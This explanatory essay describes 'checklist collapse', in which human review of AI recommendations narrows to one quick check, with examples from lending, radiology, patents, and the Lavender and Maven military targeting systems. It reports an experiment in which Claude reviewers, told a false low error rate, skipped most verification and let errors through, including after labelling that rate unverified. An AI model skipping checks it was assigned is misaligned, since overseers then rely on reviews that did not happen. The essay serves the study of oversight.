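# Checklist Collapse: When Human Review of AI Recommendations Shrinks to One Easy Check

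## What checklist collapse is

Many organisations now have a person approve an AI system's recommendations before they take effect. Banks do this with loans, hospitals with diagnoses, armies with targets and software firms with code. The reviewer is there to catch the system's mistakes and usually has a list of things to check. When recommendations arrive faster than anyone can examine them, reviewers tend to check fewer of the items, even though the official list hasn't changed.

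In an invented example, a bank's AI system recommends loans, and a reviewer must confirm five things before the money goes out: the application form is complete, the stated income matches the payslips, the documents are genuine, the applicant can afford the repayments, and the recommendation doesn't rest on illegal grounds, such as ethnicity. In her first weeks the reviewer checks all five. Then the daily queue triples. Spotting an empty box on a form takes two seconds, while assessing whether someone can afford a loan takes ten minutes. Some months later she checks only for empty boxes, sends back the forms that have them, and approves the rest.

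This is checklist collapse, in which a review that should cover several criteria shrinks to one criterion that is quick and easy to check. A criterion is one of the separate questions a reviewer should answer before approving a recommendation. The surviving check is the one reviewers still apply afterwards, here the completeness of the form. "Checklist collapse" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Most of the relevant research uses the terms automation bias, complacency, alert fatigue or rubber-stamping, each of which means something slightly different.

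### Neighbouring terms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic. They do show that a recommendation can strongly influence a single judgement, which is not quite the same as a reviewer skipping some judgements altogether.

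Complacency is reduced attention to an automated system that normally works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experimental literature, reports that it appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for the operator's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings as they become more numerous or repetitive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem, "approval fatigue", among people who use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps and ask for permission along the way. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. At least one experiment on permission prompts has examined this habit.

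Rubber-stamping is approval without any real examination. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as the usual result when a person must approve every decision at high volume. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, gives an Australian example in its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Between 2016 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that rewarded quantity over accuracy.

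The loan reviewer does not fit that last description. She opens every file and overrules the system several times a day, and she is right each time. A supervisor who goes through her record will find a real check and rejections with valid reasons, which makes a collapse harder to notice than a rubber stamp. The causes may well be familiar ones such as automation bias and fatigue, since a tired or overly trusting reviewer will keep whichever check takes the least effort. The term "checklist collapse" refers to what is left of the review, not to why it shrank.

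Some of the findings that Mitchell and colleagues gather resemble checklist collapse. Users take a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer is accurate, and experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. In each case, people judge quality by a feature that is easy to see. The findings don't show whether these people ever applied other criteria and then stopped. Press reports about Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, describe a closer match, in which officers checked little more than whether a target was male.

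### When a case counts

Three conditions have to hold together before the label fits:

- The review required several criteria.
- One of them still affects decisions, so that a recommendation which fails it gets rejected.
- The others no longer do, so that a recommendation which fails them passes as easily as one that meets them.

If no criterion affects decisions any more, the review is rubber-stamping rather than checklist collapse. If the reviewer still catches half of the unaffordable loans, her review has weakened but not collapsed. The conditions concern her decisions, so a review can meet them even if she still ticks all five boxes on every file.

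Some reviews are narrow by design. The EDPS gives the example of a system that labels an image as showing a person driving. A reviewer can confirm the label in a moment, but judging whether the image shows a traffic offence takes longer and requires a different kind of thought. If a team's whole job is to confirm labels, its single check is not checklist collapse, provided that someone else judges the offences.

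Sensible trust in an accurate system is harder to tell apart from checklist collapse. Suppose the bank tests the AI system's income matching on several thousand old files, finds almost no errors, and takes that question off the reviewer's list. She now relies on the system, but there is evidence to support this, and a manager has taken responsibility for the change. In a collapse, nobody decides to drop the criterion. It stays on the list, and the managers still believe that someone applies it.

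In a middle case, a reviewer stops checking affordability because months have passed without a problem. She might be right to stop, but those months are poor evidence, because an unaffordable loan is discovered only when the borrower defaults, perhaps a year later and by another department.

### Approval rate and catch rate

Two numbers help distinguish these situations. The approval rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers accept. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations they stop, either overall or for one criterion. The table below covers 100 of the bank's recommendations, ten of them wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, each wrong recommendation fails only one criterion, and the reviewer never rejects a sound one.

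| Criterion | Wrong recommendations | Full review stops | Collapsed review stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form is complete | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Income matches payslips | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Documents are genuine | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repayments are affordable | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grounds are lawful | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **All five** | **10** | **9** | **6** |
| Approval rate | | 91% | 94% |
| Overall catch rate | | 90% | 60% |

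The approval rates differ by three points, which a manager could easily attribute to a good week. Even the overall catch rate of 60% looks respectable, because most of the errors are of the easy kind. The collapse is visible only in the catch rate for each criterion. On the four harder criteria, the full review stops three errors out of four and the collapsed review stops none. If the bank's website started refusing incomplete forms, the reviewer's six rejections would disappear and her approval rate would climb to 100%, because incomplete forms were the only errors she was catching.

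Real approval rates are just as ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS observes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was. If the system were wrong in 5% of cases, perfect oversight would produce a 95% approval rate, but so would rejecting 5% of its recommendations at random.

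The catch rate is the better measure, but an institution cannot calculate it from its own records. Naito (2026) explains why in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review overload in fields such as patent examination. If *V* is the number of items, *p* the share that contain an error and *d* the probability that a reviewer detects it, the institution sees *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*). In the collapsed review above, *V* = 100, *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.6, so the institution sees six errors and misses four. All six detected errors are incomplete forms, so a manager who learns from the rejections will conclude that incomplete forms are the system's main weakness.

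People also disagree about what counts as an error for some criteria. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring system whose maker promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. By the maker's standard this signals unfairness, but the employer's reviewer may look at the same seven people and judge the process fair. European discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. The same is true of checklist collapse, since one approved bad loan could be an ordinary slip.

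### Bainbridge's argument

The idea that people monitor machines poorly is much older than current AI. Bainbridge (1983), writing about process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and do whatever the designers could not automate. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens.

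A deeper problem, according to Bainbridge, is that checking the computer's decisions is an impossible task. The computer has the job because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, so an operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only ask, at a more general level, whether its decisions look "acceptable". But if the computer took over because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how the operator should judge its decisions.

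The half-hour limit does not apply neatly to a loan reviewer, who handles a steady stream of files that each need a decision rather than watching a dial that hardly moves. Another of Bainbridge's observations applies better. Plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but she noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A reviewer can fill in a form with five tick-boxes in the same way. Bainbridge also pointed out that people keep the knowledge a task requires only by using it and getting feedback on it. A reviewer who has not assessed affordability for a year will be slower and worse at it, so she has another reason to skip it.

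Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reports no new experiment, and some of its evidence concerns general uses of AI, such as essay writing, rather than approval work. The claim that approvers lose skill therefore remains a plausible extrapolation.

### Why institutions rely on approval anyway

A human approver gives an institution someone who can answer for the decision and might notice what the designers did not foresee. Bainbridge remarked that the public may refuse to accept high-risk systems without a human component. Lawmakers have since written that expectation into law. Naito calls human review "a load-bearing safeguard" and points out that the rules are based on the assumption that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, regardless of volume.

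The main European rule is Article 14 of the EU AI Act (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The provider (the company that develops the system) must deliver it in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. This check seems narrow by design, since it confirms who the person is without deciding what should happen to them.

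These duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing whether individuals are creditworthy, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association.

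Laux and Ruschemeier find it odd that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They also see a mismatch, because the explicit obligation falls on the provider while the bias arises at the organisation that uses the system and controls workload and working conditions. They warn that providers may treat printing a notice as enough to meet the obligation. A notice would probably achieve little, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The EDPS, by contrast, cites earlier research as showing that exposing operators to system failures during training can reduce it. With checklist collapse, the loan reviewer could also read the notice, reflect honestly, and decide that it does not describe her, since she rejects recommendations every day.

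The EDPS sets a more demanding standard. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it lists four conditions for effectiveness: a means to override the system, access to the relevant information, the real authority to use both, and intentions that fit the role. The loan reviewer arguably meets all four, but she lacks time, which the EDPS treats separately as something the organisation has to provide.

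Reviewers' intentions may still influence which check they keep. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was built to reduce bias and another was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. If that holds in daily work, reviewers are more likely to drop a check that protects the applicant than one that protects the bank, even when both take equally long.

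AI researchers face a version of this problem when they ask people to judge the work of models that are faster or more knowledgeable than the judges. Scalable oversight is their name for methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided, often by using other AI systems. In critique, a second model points out flaws in the work. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. Decomposition splits a large question into smaller ones that a person can answer. At the bank, the reviewer might read in a critique that the repayments would take up most of the applicant's income, which would save her ten minutes of working it out. Naito objects that a fallible AI checker needs checking itself, and that a person who approves something by relying on an unverified checker certifies something that no one has reviewed. The reviewer would still have the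 same queue, and her quickest check would be to confirm that a critique was there without reading it.

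## Working out whether reviewers have time for the review

The loan reviewer's queue tripled while her list of five checks stayed the same. A manager can work out in a few minutes whether a queue like hers leaves time for the review on paper. If *V* items arrive in a shift, a full review of one item takes *L* seconds, and the reviewers have *C* seconds between them, they can review everything in full only if

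*C* ≥ *V* × *L*

The condition comes from Naito, who calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis about how much institutions can handle. The coverage ratio, *C*/(*VL*), is the time available divided by the time needed. Reviewers have time for the whole review if the ratio is at least 1. At 0.5, they have time for only half of it and must either skip half the items or do less on each one.

### A worked example

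Suppose one reviewer works an eight-hour shift, or 28,800 seconds, and has five criteria to apply to each item. One item in ten is wrong. Each wrong item fails exactly one criterion, and she always spots the error if she applies that criterion.

| Criterion | Seconds per item | Share of errors it exposes | Errors found per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5% | 3.6 |
| B | 60 | 20% | 1.2 |
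| C | 120 | 25% | 0.75 |
| D | 180 | 25% | 0.5 |
| E | 235 | 25% | 0.4 |

Checking all five criteria takes 600 seconds, so a shift has time for 48 full reviews. If 300 items arrive, the coverage ratio is 0.16 and each item gets 96 seconds. A and B fit in that time, but adding C would take 185 seconds. If 1,440 items arrive, the ratio is 0.03, each item gets 20 seconds, and only A fits.

The reviewer could also review 48 of the 300 items properly and approve the other 252 unread. That would stop about 4.8 of the 30 errors, while applying checks A and B to all 300 items would stop 7.5. So when time is short, applying a few checks to every item can stop more errors than fully reviewing a few items. But applying only A to all 300 would stop 1.5 errors, fewer than reviewing 48 items properly.

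When a reviewer does only A, time pressure fully explains it at 1,440 items but cannot explain it at 300, where the reviewer has 96 seconds per item and uses five. A manager who sees this at 300 items should look for another cause before hiring more reviewers.

*L* should include more than the checking itself. Naito divides the work into triage (deciding what kind of statement an output contains, and so what standard applies to it), judgement, and response, such as writing a reasoned rejection. If each rejection in the example took a further ten minutes to write up, the average item would need 660 seconds and the shift would cover 43 items. The reviewer spends those extra minutes only when she finds something wrong, which gives her a small incentive not to find it. *C* is also lower than the length of the shift suggests, because people take breaks and get tired.

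*V* is hard to predict from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Volume may also keep growing. The example needs seven reviewers for 300 items and thirty for 1,440. By Naito's calculation, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the review staff postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the AI company Anthropic's prediction that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. The paper argues that volume alone could overwhelm reviewers long before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand.

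### Why the quickest check survives

Reviewers catch fewer errors by checking criterion A than by checking any other criterion, but they catch the most per hour, nine times as many as with E. A reviewer who is short of time and wants to catch as many errors as possible should therefore start with A, and so should one whose manager counts rejections.

It is also easy for the reviewer to prove that she did A. If she sends back a form with an empty box, anyone can see that she looked and that she was right. But if she spends four minutes deciding that a loan is affordable, the file is marked "approved", just as it would be if she had spent no time on it. Something similar may have happened in an experiment that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises, in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults, and they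 felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible sign.

Blame may also matter. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, note that radiologists can be sued for missing a target that is visible in hindsight, although people who search for a letter T among Ls reliably miss 5–10% of the Ts in plain view. A loan reviewer can defend a misjudgment of affordability as a matter of opinion but has no such excuse for overlooking an empty box. None of this evidence separates the effects of blame or ease of proof from those of a lack of time, so blame and ease of proof remain plausible but untested explanations.

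Better evidence about time comes from patents. US patent examiners get less time per application whenever they are promoted to a higher pay grade. For artificial intelligence applications, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 hours at GS-14. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) uses 1.4 million applications to compare about 9,000 examiners with their own earlier records as they were promoted. As their time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

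Rejections for obviousness fell most, and they are the slowest to prepare because an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents and argue that a specialist would have combined them. Rejections for lack of novelty, which need only one earlier document, showed a smaller and less consistent drop. Rejections for subject matter that the law does not allow to be patented, which require no search, did not fall. By law, an examiner who gives no reason for refusal must grant the patent, so running out of time also favours approval. After four years, owners were 21 percentage points less likely to renew patents from GS-14 examiners than patents from GS-7 examiners, which suggests the additional patents were worth less.

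The patent data support a much milder claim than checklist collapse, which is that reviewers with less time cut back most on the check that takes longest. Obviousness still accounted for about 45% of all rejections on average, and its share fell by only 4.4 points between the lowest and highest grades. The examiners were also judging applications from people and firms, not recommendations from an AI system.

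Promotion changes other things too. Senior examiners can sign off on their own decisions, so they may just have less supervision. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates jump at each promotion and then drift down over the following years, which is hard to reconcile with examiners gradually ceasing to try. In a chapter of *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* written with Pairolero and Teodorescu, Wilson-deGrazia (2019) offered a rival explanation after Frakes and Wasserman published their final version in 2017. Experienced examiners often negotiate changes with the applicant before issuing their first decision. Once they account for these changes, Wilson-deGrazia and her coauthors find that approvals at the first decision rise only at GS-14, and by less than earlier work suggested.

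That weakens the case, because a problem settled by negotiation never appears in the records as a rejection, but it doesn't obviously explain the lower renewal rates. Wilson-deGrazia did much of the work while at the patent office, which gave him access to internal data but also tied him to the institution being criticized. The effect that remains at GS-14 could come from limited time, light supervision or both.

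### How missed errors lower effort further

If a reviewer drops B at 300 items, the reason must be something other than time. It may be her own record of how often the system is wrong.

| Criteria applied to 300 items | Errors stopped, out of 30 | Error rate in the record |
|---|---|---|
| All five, by seven reviewers | 30 | 10% |
| A and B | 7.5 | 2.5% |
| A only | 1.5 | 0.5% |

The system did not improve between the first row and the last, but reviewers found fewer errors. A reviewer who judges the system by this record will think it more accurate than it is, put less effort into reviewing, and then find even fewer errors.

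To see how far this feedback loop can go, suppose every error that gets through takes someone three hours to fix. At the true error rate of 10%, 2.5% of items fail criterion E, so applying it saves an average of 270 seconds per item and takes 235. All five criteria are worth applying. Lack of time then forces the reviewer to apply only A and B, so she records an error rate of 2.5%. At that rate, B appears to save 54 seconds per item and takes 60, so she drops it. With A alone, she records a rate of 0.5%, and even A no longer seems worth its five seconds. If she keeps applying it, the reason is probably habit or a wish to show that she checked something.

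If she knew that A and B expose only a quarter of all errors, she could correct the figure by multiplying 2.5% by four. But nobody knows that share unless someone has reviewed a sample of items in full.

Institutions can make the same mistake on a larger scale. The advocacy blog Patent Progress (2018) described how the US patent office reviewed at least four of each examiner's decisions a year, then divided the errors it found by all the decisions that examiner had issued, so unreviewed decisions counted as correct. An examiner who issued 73 decisions, the average, could get all four reviewed decisions wrong and still have an error rate below 5.5%, which earned a "commendable" rating.

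Psychologists have found that rarity by itself makes people miss things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described this low-prevalence effect in 2005, using laboratory tasks in which people search a display for a target that is present in only some trials. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, making the target rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%. People's ability to distinguish a target from everything else hardly changed when targets were rare, but they needed much more evidence before reporting one. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished.

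The effect also appears in clinical work. The news report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which breast-imaging specialists read the same cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a session where it was common.

A study by Mitroff and Biggs bears more directly on how reviewers stop applying particular criteria. They analysed a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff attributes this to searchers paying less attention to targets that hardly ever turn up.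 A reviewer who has stopped applying a criterion never finds the errors it would catch, so they will seem extremely rare to her, however common they are.

It is uncertain how strong this effect is in an approval queue. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Most reviewers get much less feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen their idea of the target as it becomes rarer. A loan reviewer might then start rejecting forms for trivial blanks, which would make criterion A stricter without bringing back the others. The cause is also disputed. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. *Reducing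 the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that mixing known targets into the stream can reduce the effect, and reviewers' managers can similarly seed errors into the queue.

### A false error rate

The feedback loop depends on what reviewers believe about accuracy. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, changed that belief directly, using language models rather than people as reviewers. Each reviewer was a separate session of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 that checked a short brief containing nine financial figures. It could look up the source of each figure, and was told that each lookup would take three minutes and a missed error would lose ten hours.

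In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and no error got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it was checking less rather than getting worse at recognising errors.

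The model's choice not to check made sense given the stated error rate of 3%. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so checking everything is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. A warning didn't solve the problem. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, it labelled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

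The result supports one link in the loop, that believing the error rate is low leads to less checking, in one model with explicit costs. It doesn't show a review narrowing to its easiest criterion, because every lookup cost the same. In a related test where the stated error rate was true, 96% of reviews included either no lookups or all nine. By the definitions used for the loan reviewer, a review with no lookups is closer to rubber-stamping than to checklist collapse. People might behave differently, especially if someone could ask them afterwards what they had checked.

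### When less checking makes sense

If the system is accurate, checking less may be the right decision. Most people would not recheck a calculator's output, and according to the news report on breast screening, the low-prevalence effect is "probably adaptive" in most circumstances.

Lijo gives this objection a precise form. Let *κ* be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *c* the cost in minutes of an error that gets through, and *R* the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds. Checking stops paying when the share of wrong items falls below

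*κ* / (*c* − *R*)

With values of 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. Above it, a well-informed reviewer in Lijo's basic model checks longer as the error rate rises, and always lets through the same 0.85%. A more accurate system therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its own error rate drops below the threshold. This trade-off holds however quickly checking finds errors, though the exact result depends on that speed.

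The five-criterion example leads to the same conclusion. If only 1% of items were wrong and each missed error wasted three hours, A would save 5.4 seconds per item and take five, while B to E would each take more time than they saved. A sensible reviewer would apply only A. She would behave exactly like a reviewer whose system is wrong 10% of the time and who has lost track of that error rate. An observer could not tell which case it is by watching them work or counting the errors they find.

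Someone has to measure the error rate separately, by reviewing a sample in full. If *n* items pass with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To justify dropping B in the example, fewer than 0.56% of items must fail it, so about 540 sampled items must all pass. At 60 seconds each, that takes nine hours. E needs only about 140 items, but each takes longer, so the total is also about nine hours. Most organisations would lose more by running an unnecessary check or dropping a necessary one.

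In one case in Lijo's study, the results supported less review. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no natural errors. That puts its error rate below about 2.1%, and a full check becomes worthwhile only at 4.5%. A reviewer that didn't know about this record checked every line of 20 of its briefs and corrected nothing. Having the smaller model write and the reviewer check cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the brief alone.

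When the error rate is uncertain, overestimating the system's accuracy can lose more time than underestimating it. With Lijo's values, a reviewer who thinks the system is ten times more accurate than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per item, counting later repairs, while one who thinks it is ten times less accurate loses about seven. Naito points out that higher volume can also cancel out a gain in accuracy. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the queue grows from 48 items to 300, the number of wrong items rises from about five to six, and without a review all six get through.

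The calculation also treats every error as equally serious, which is rarely true. An incomplete form may take an hour to fix, while an unlawful refusal can end in court. If errors under E take thirty hours each to deal with instead of three, E is worth its 235 seconds even when only 1% of items are wrong. The reviewer may not think so, because she has to do the check herself, while someone else usually deals with the error.

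## Recognising it in military targeting

The closest reported match to checklist collapse comes from the Israeli army's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza, even though a mistake in military targeting can kill a family. Anonymous officers gave this account, and the army disputes it.

### What the officers described

In April 2024 the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers, who are identified only by initials. All six had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets.

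According to the officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) also describes the army using such ratings to label people as military targets. In the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Their homes became possible targets too, because the army often bombed suspects there at night, when their families were with them.

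Ynetnews reports, citing the same sources, that intelligence staff checked a random sample, put Lavender's accuracy at 90%, and then got approval to use it widely. The army therefore accepted a known error rate of about 10%.

One officer told Abraham that analysts at first checked that Lavender hadn't made a mistake, but later relied on it and confirmed only that the target was a man, which they could quickly tell from a voice. This took about 20 seconds per target. Nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had picked that person. A strike still needed a separate estimate of how many civilians it would kill.

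Lack of time doesn't fully explain why the officer spent only 20 seconds on each target. The officer spoke of handling dozens of targets a day, and even a hundred would take only 33 minutes at that pace. Other duties may have filled the rest of the shift, but a few more minutes per target would have let a reviewer look at some of the intelligence. The officers also knew the error rate, which a loan reviewer might lose track of.

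Pressure from above is a more likely cause. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," an intelligence officer says in the Ynetnews report. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary by Ben Daniel (2026), retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When Prime Minister Netanyahu heard that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, he asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

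### What a check for men could catch

The officers treated a woman on the list as a sign of a mistake, since the armed groups' fighters are men. Checking for men caught that kind of error, but being male is almost no evidence that someone is a fighter. If Lavender had picked names at random from the whole population, about half would have passed this check.

Abraham's sources described several ways in which the system went wrong. The table sets each of them against the surviving check.

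| Person wrongly marked | Would a check for men stop the error? |
|---|---|
| A police officer or civil defence worker whose communications resemble a militant's | Only if the worker is a woman |
| A militant's relative | It would stop a wife or sister, but not a brother or son |
| Someone with the same name and nickname as a militant | Rarely, because the other person is usually a man too |
| Someone using a phone that a militant once owned | Only if the phone went to a woman |

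The check would also miss a man who had left the group, and a teenage boy whose voice had broken.

If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them were wrong. If a quarter of those were women, checking only that the target was male would stop 925 errors and let through 2,775, all of them men or boys. The true share of women is unknown, but it may well have been lower than a quarter, because a system that looks for people who resemble known militants will mostly find men.

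The sample that produced the 90% figure could not make up for the missing checks, because it gave the army an estimate of how many names were wrong but an analyst could not use it to identify them. An error rate of one in ten is a strong reason to keep checking when each error may kill the wrong man and the people he lives with, whereas a bank might decide that a small error rate makes a ten-minute check uneconomic.

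### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, which published its own report on the officers' testimony. The IDF denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack.

The IDF adds that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It says the military advantage and expected harm to civilians are also assessed individually, not "categorically". But the officers told Abraham that the army had set general limits in advance, allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant in the first weeks.

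Most of the statement describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott tries to reconcile them on this basis. Elliott notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second review, and hypothesises that the army built Lavender and similar tools to help analysts, but that officers began using them to validate targets after the attack of 7 October 2023.

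Elliott supports this with the pace of the bombing. The IDF announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. The Israeli academic Tal Mimran estimates that at most about 50 lawyers served the relevant command. Elliott guesses from this that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time, and finds it implausible that so few could review that many diligently.

His figures would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target if they divided the work. That may be too short for a proper legal review, but it is about fifty times longer than 20 seconds. The 3,600 targets also included sites that the army probably knew about before the war. The calculation is evidence of haste, but it offers little support for the more specific claim about checking only for men.

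Mimran and Gal Dahan, another Israeli academic whom Elliott cites, say that tools like Lavender are used very early in the targeting process. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers later examine the recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send targets back. If so, a poor check by the analyst did not necessarily decide the outcome. But the later reviewers could catch the error only if they checked the person's identity again instead of relying on the analyst's approval.

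In comments under Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox raised several objections:

- Estimating collateral damage is a separate process from selecting a target, and not every attack requires the formal version.
- A military lawyer need not review every file, because commanders learn to apply the law themselves.
- Intelligence and operations staff should work closely together, whereas Elliott wanted a firewall between them.
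- Anonymous press sources are too weak a basis for accusing an army of widespread crimes.

Elliott replied that most of the early targets were not urgent enough to justify shortened procedures and that Israel itself relies on legal review when it defends its air strikes. He also argued that people with such information have good reason to stay anonymous and that the IDF's own statements matched many of their claims.

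Cox's last objection is the most damaging. Nobody outside the army can question the six officers or learn how typical their experience was. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, likewise says outsiders can't fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. But Cox says little about the 20-second check, and if lawyers do not see every file, the analyst's check matters more. Cox's own career also shows what a slower review can achieve. He took part in thousands of target reviews and says his concerns several times prevented a strike that would have killed civilians.

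Lavender meets the definition of checklist collapse only if the two accounts are combined. The IDF said that the review required several criteria, which is the first condition. The officers said that analysts still checked whether the target was a man but had stopped checking the rest, which are the other two.

However, if the officers are right that the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, someone in authority may have decided to drop the other criteria. Narrowing the review by order would count as a collapse only if the full directives stayed in force and senior commanders or the public still believed that analysts followed them. The statement to the Guardian suggests that at least the public was meant to believe this.

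### Maven Smart System

The American counterpart is better documented as a piece of software, but much less is known about how people review its output. Maven Smart System grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the workflow from public demonstrations and company documents:

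1. The software collects data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. The US command for the Middle East was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models look for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one.
3. A person reviews the label and selects a target.
4. The software ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
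5. The person chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

Analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, and CSIS writes that the system makes this "quick and straightforward". Quick validation saves time if the analyst's remaining question is easy, such as whether the object in the box is a truck. It is harder to tell from an image whether the truck is military or civilian. The EDPS's example of the driving photograph also pairs an easy label with a difficult judgement that depends on it.

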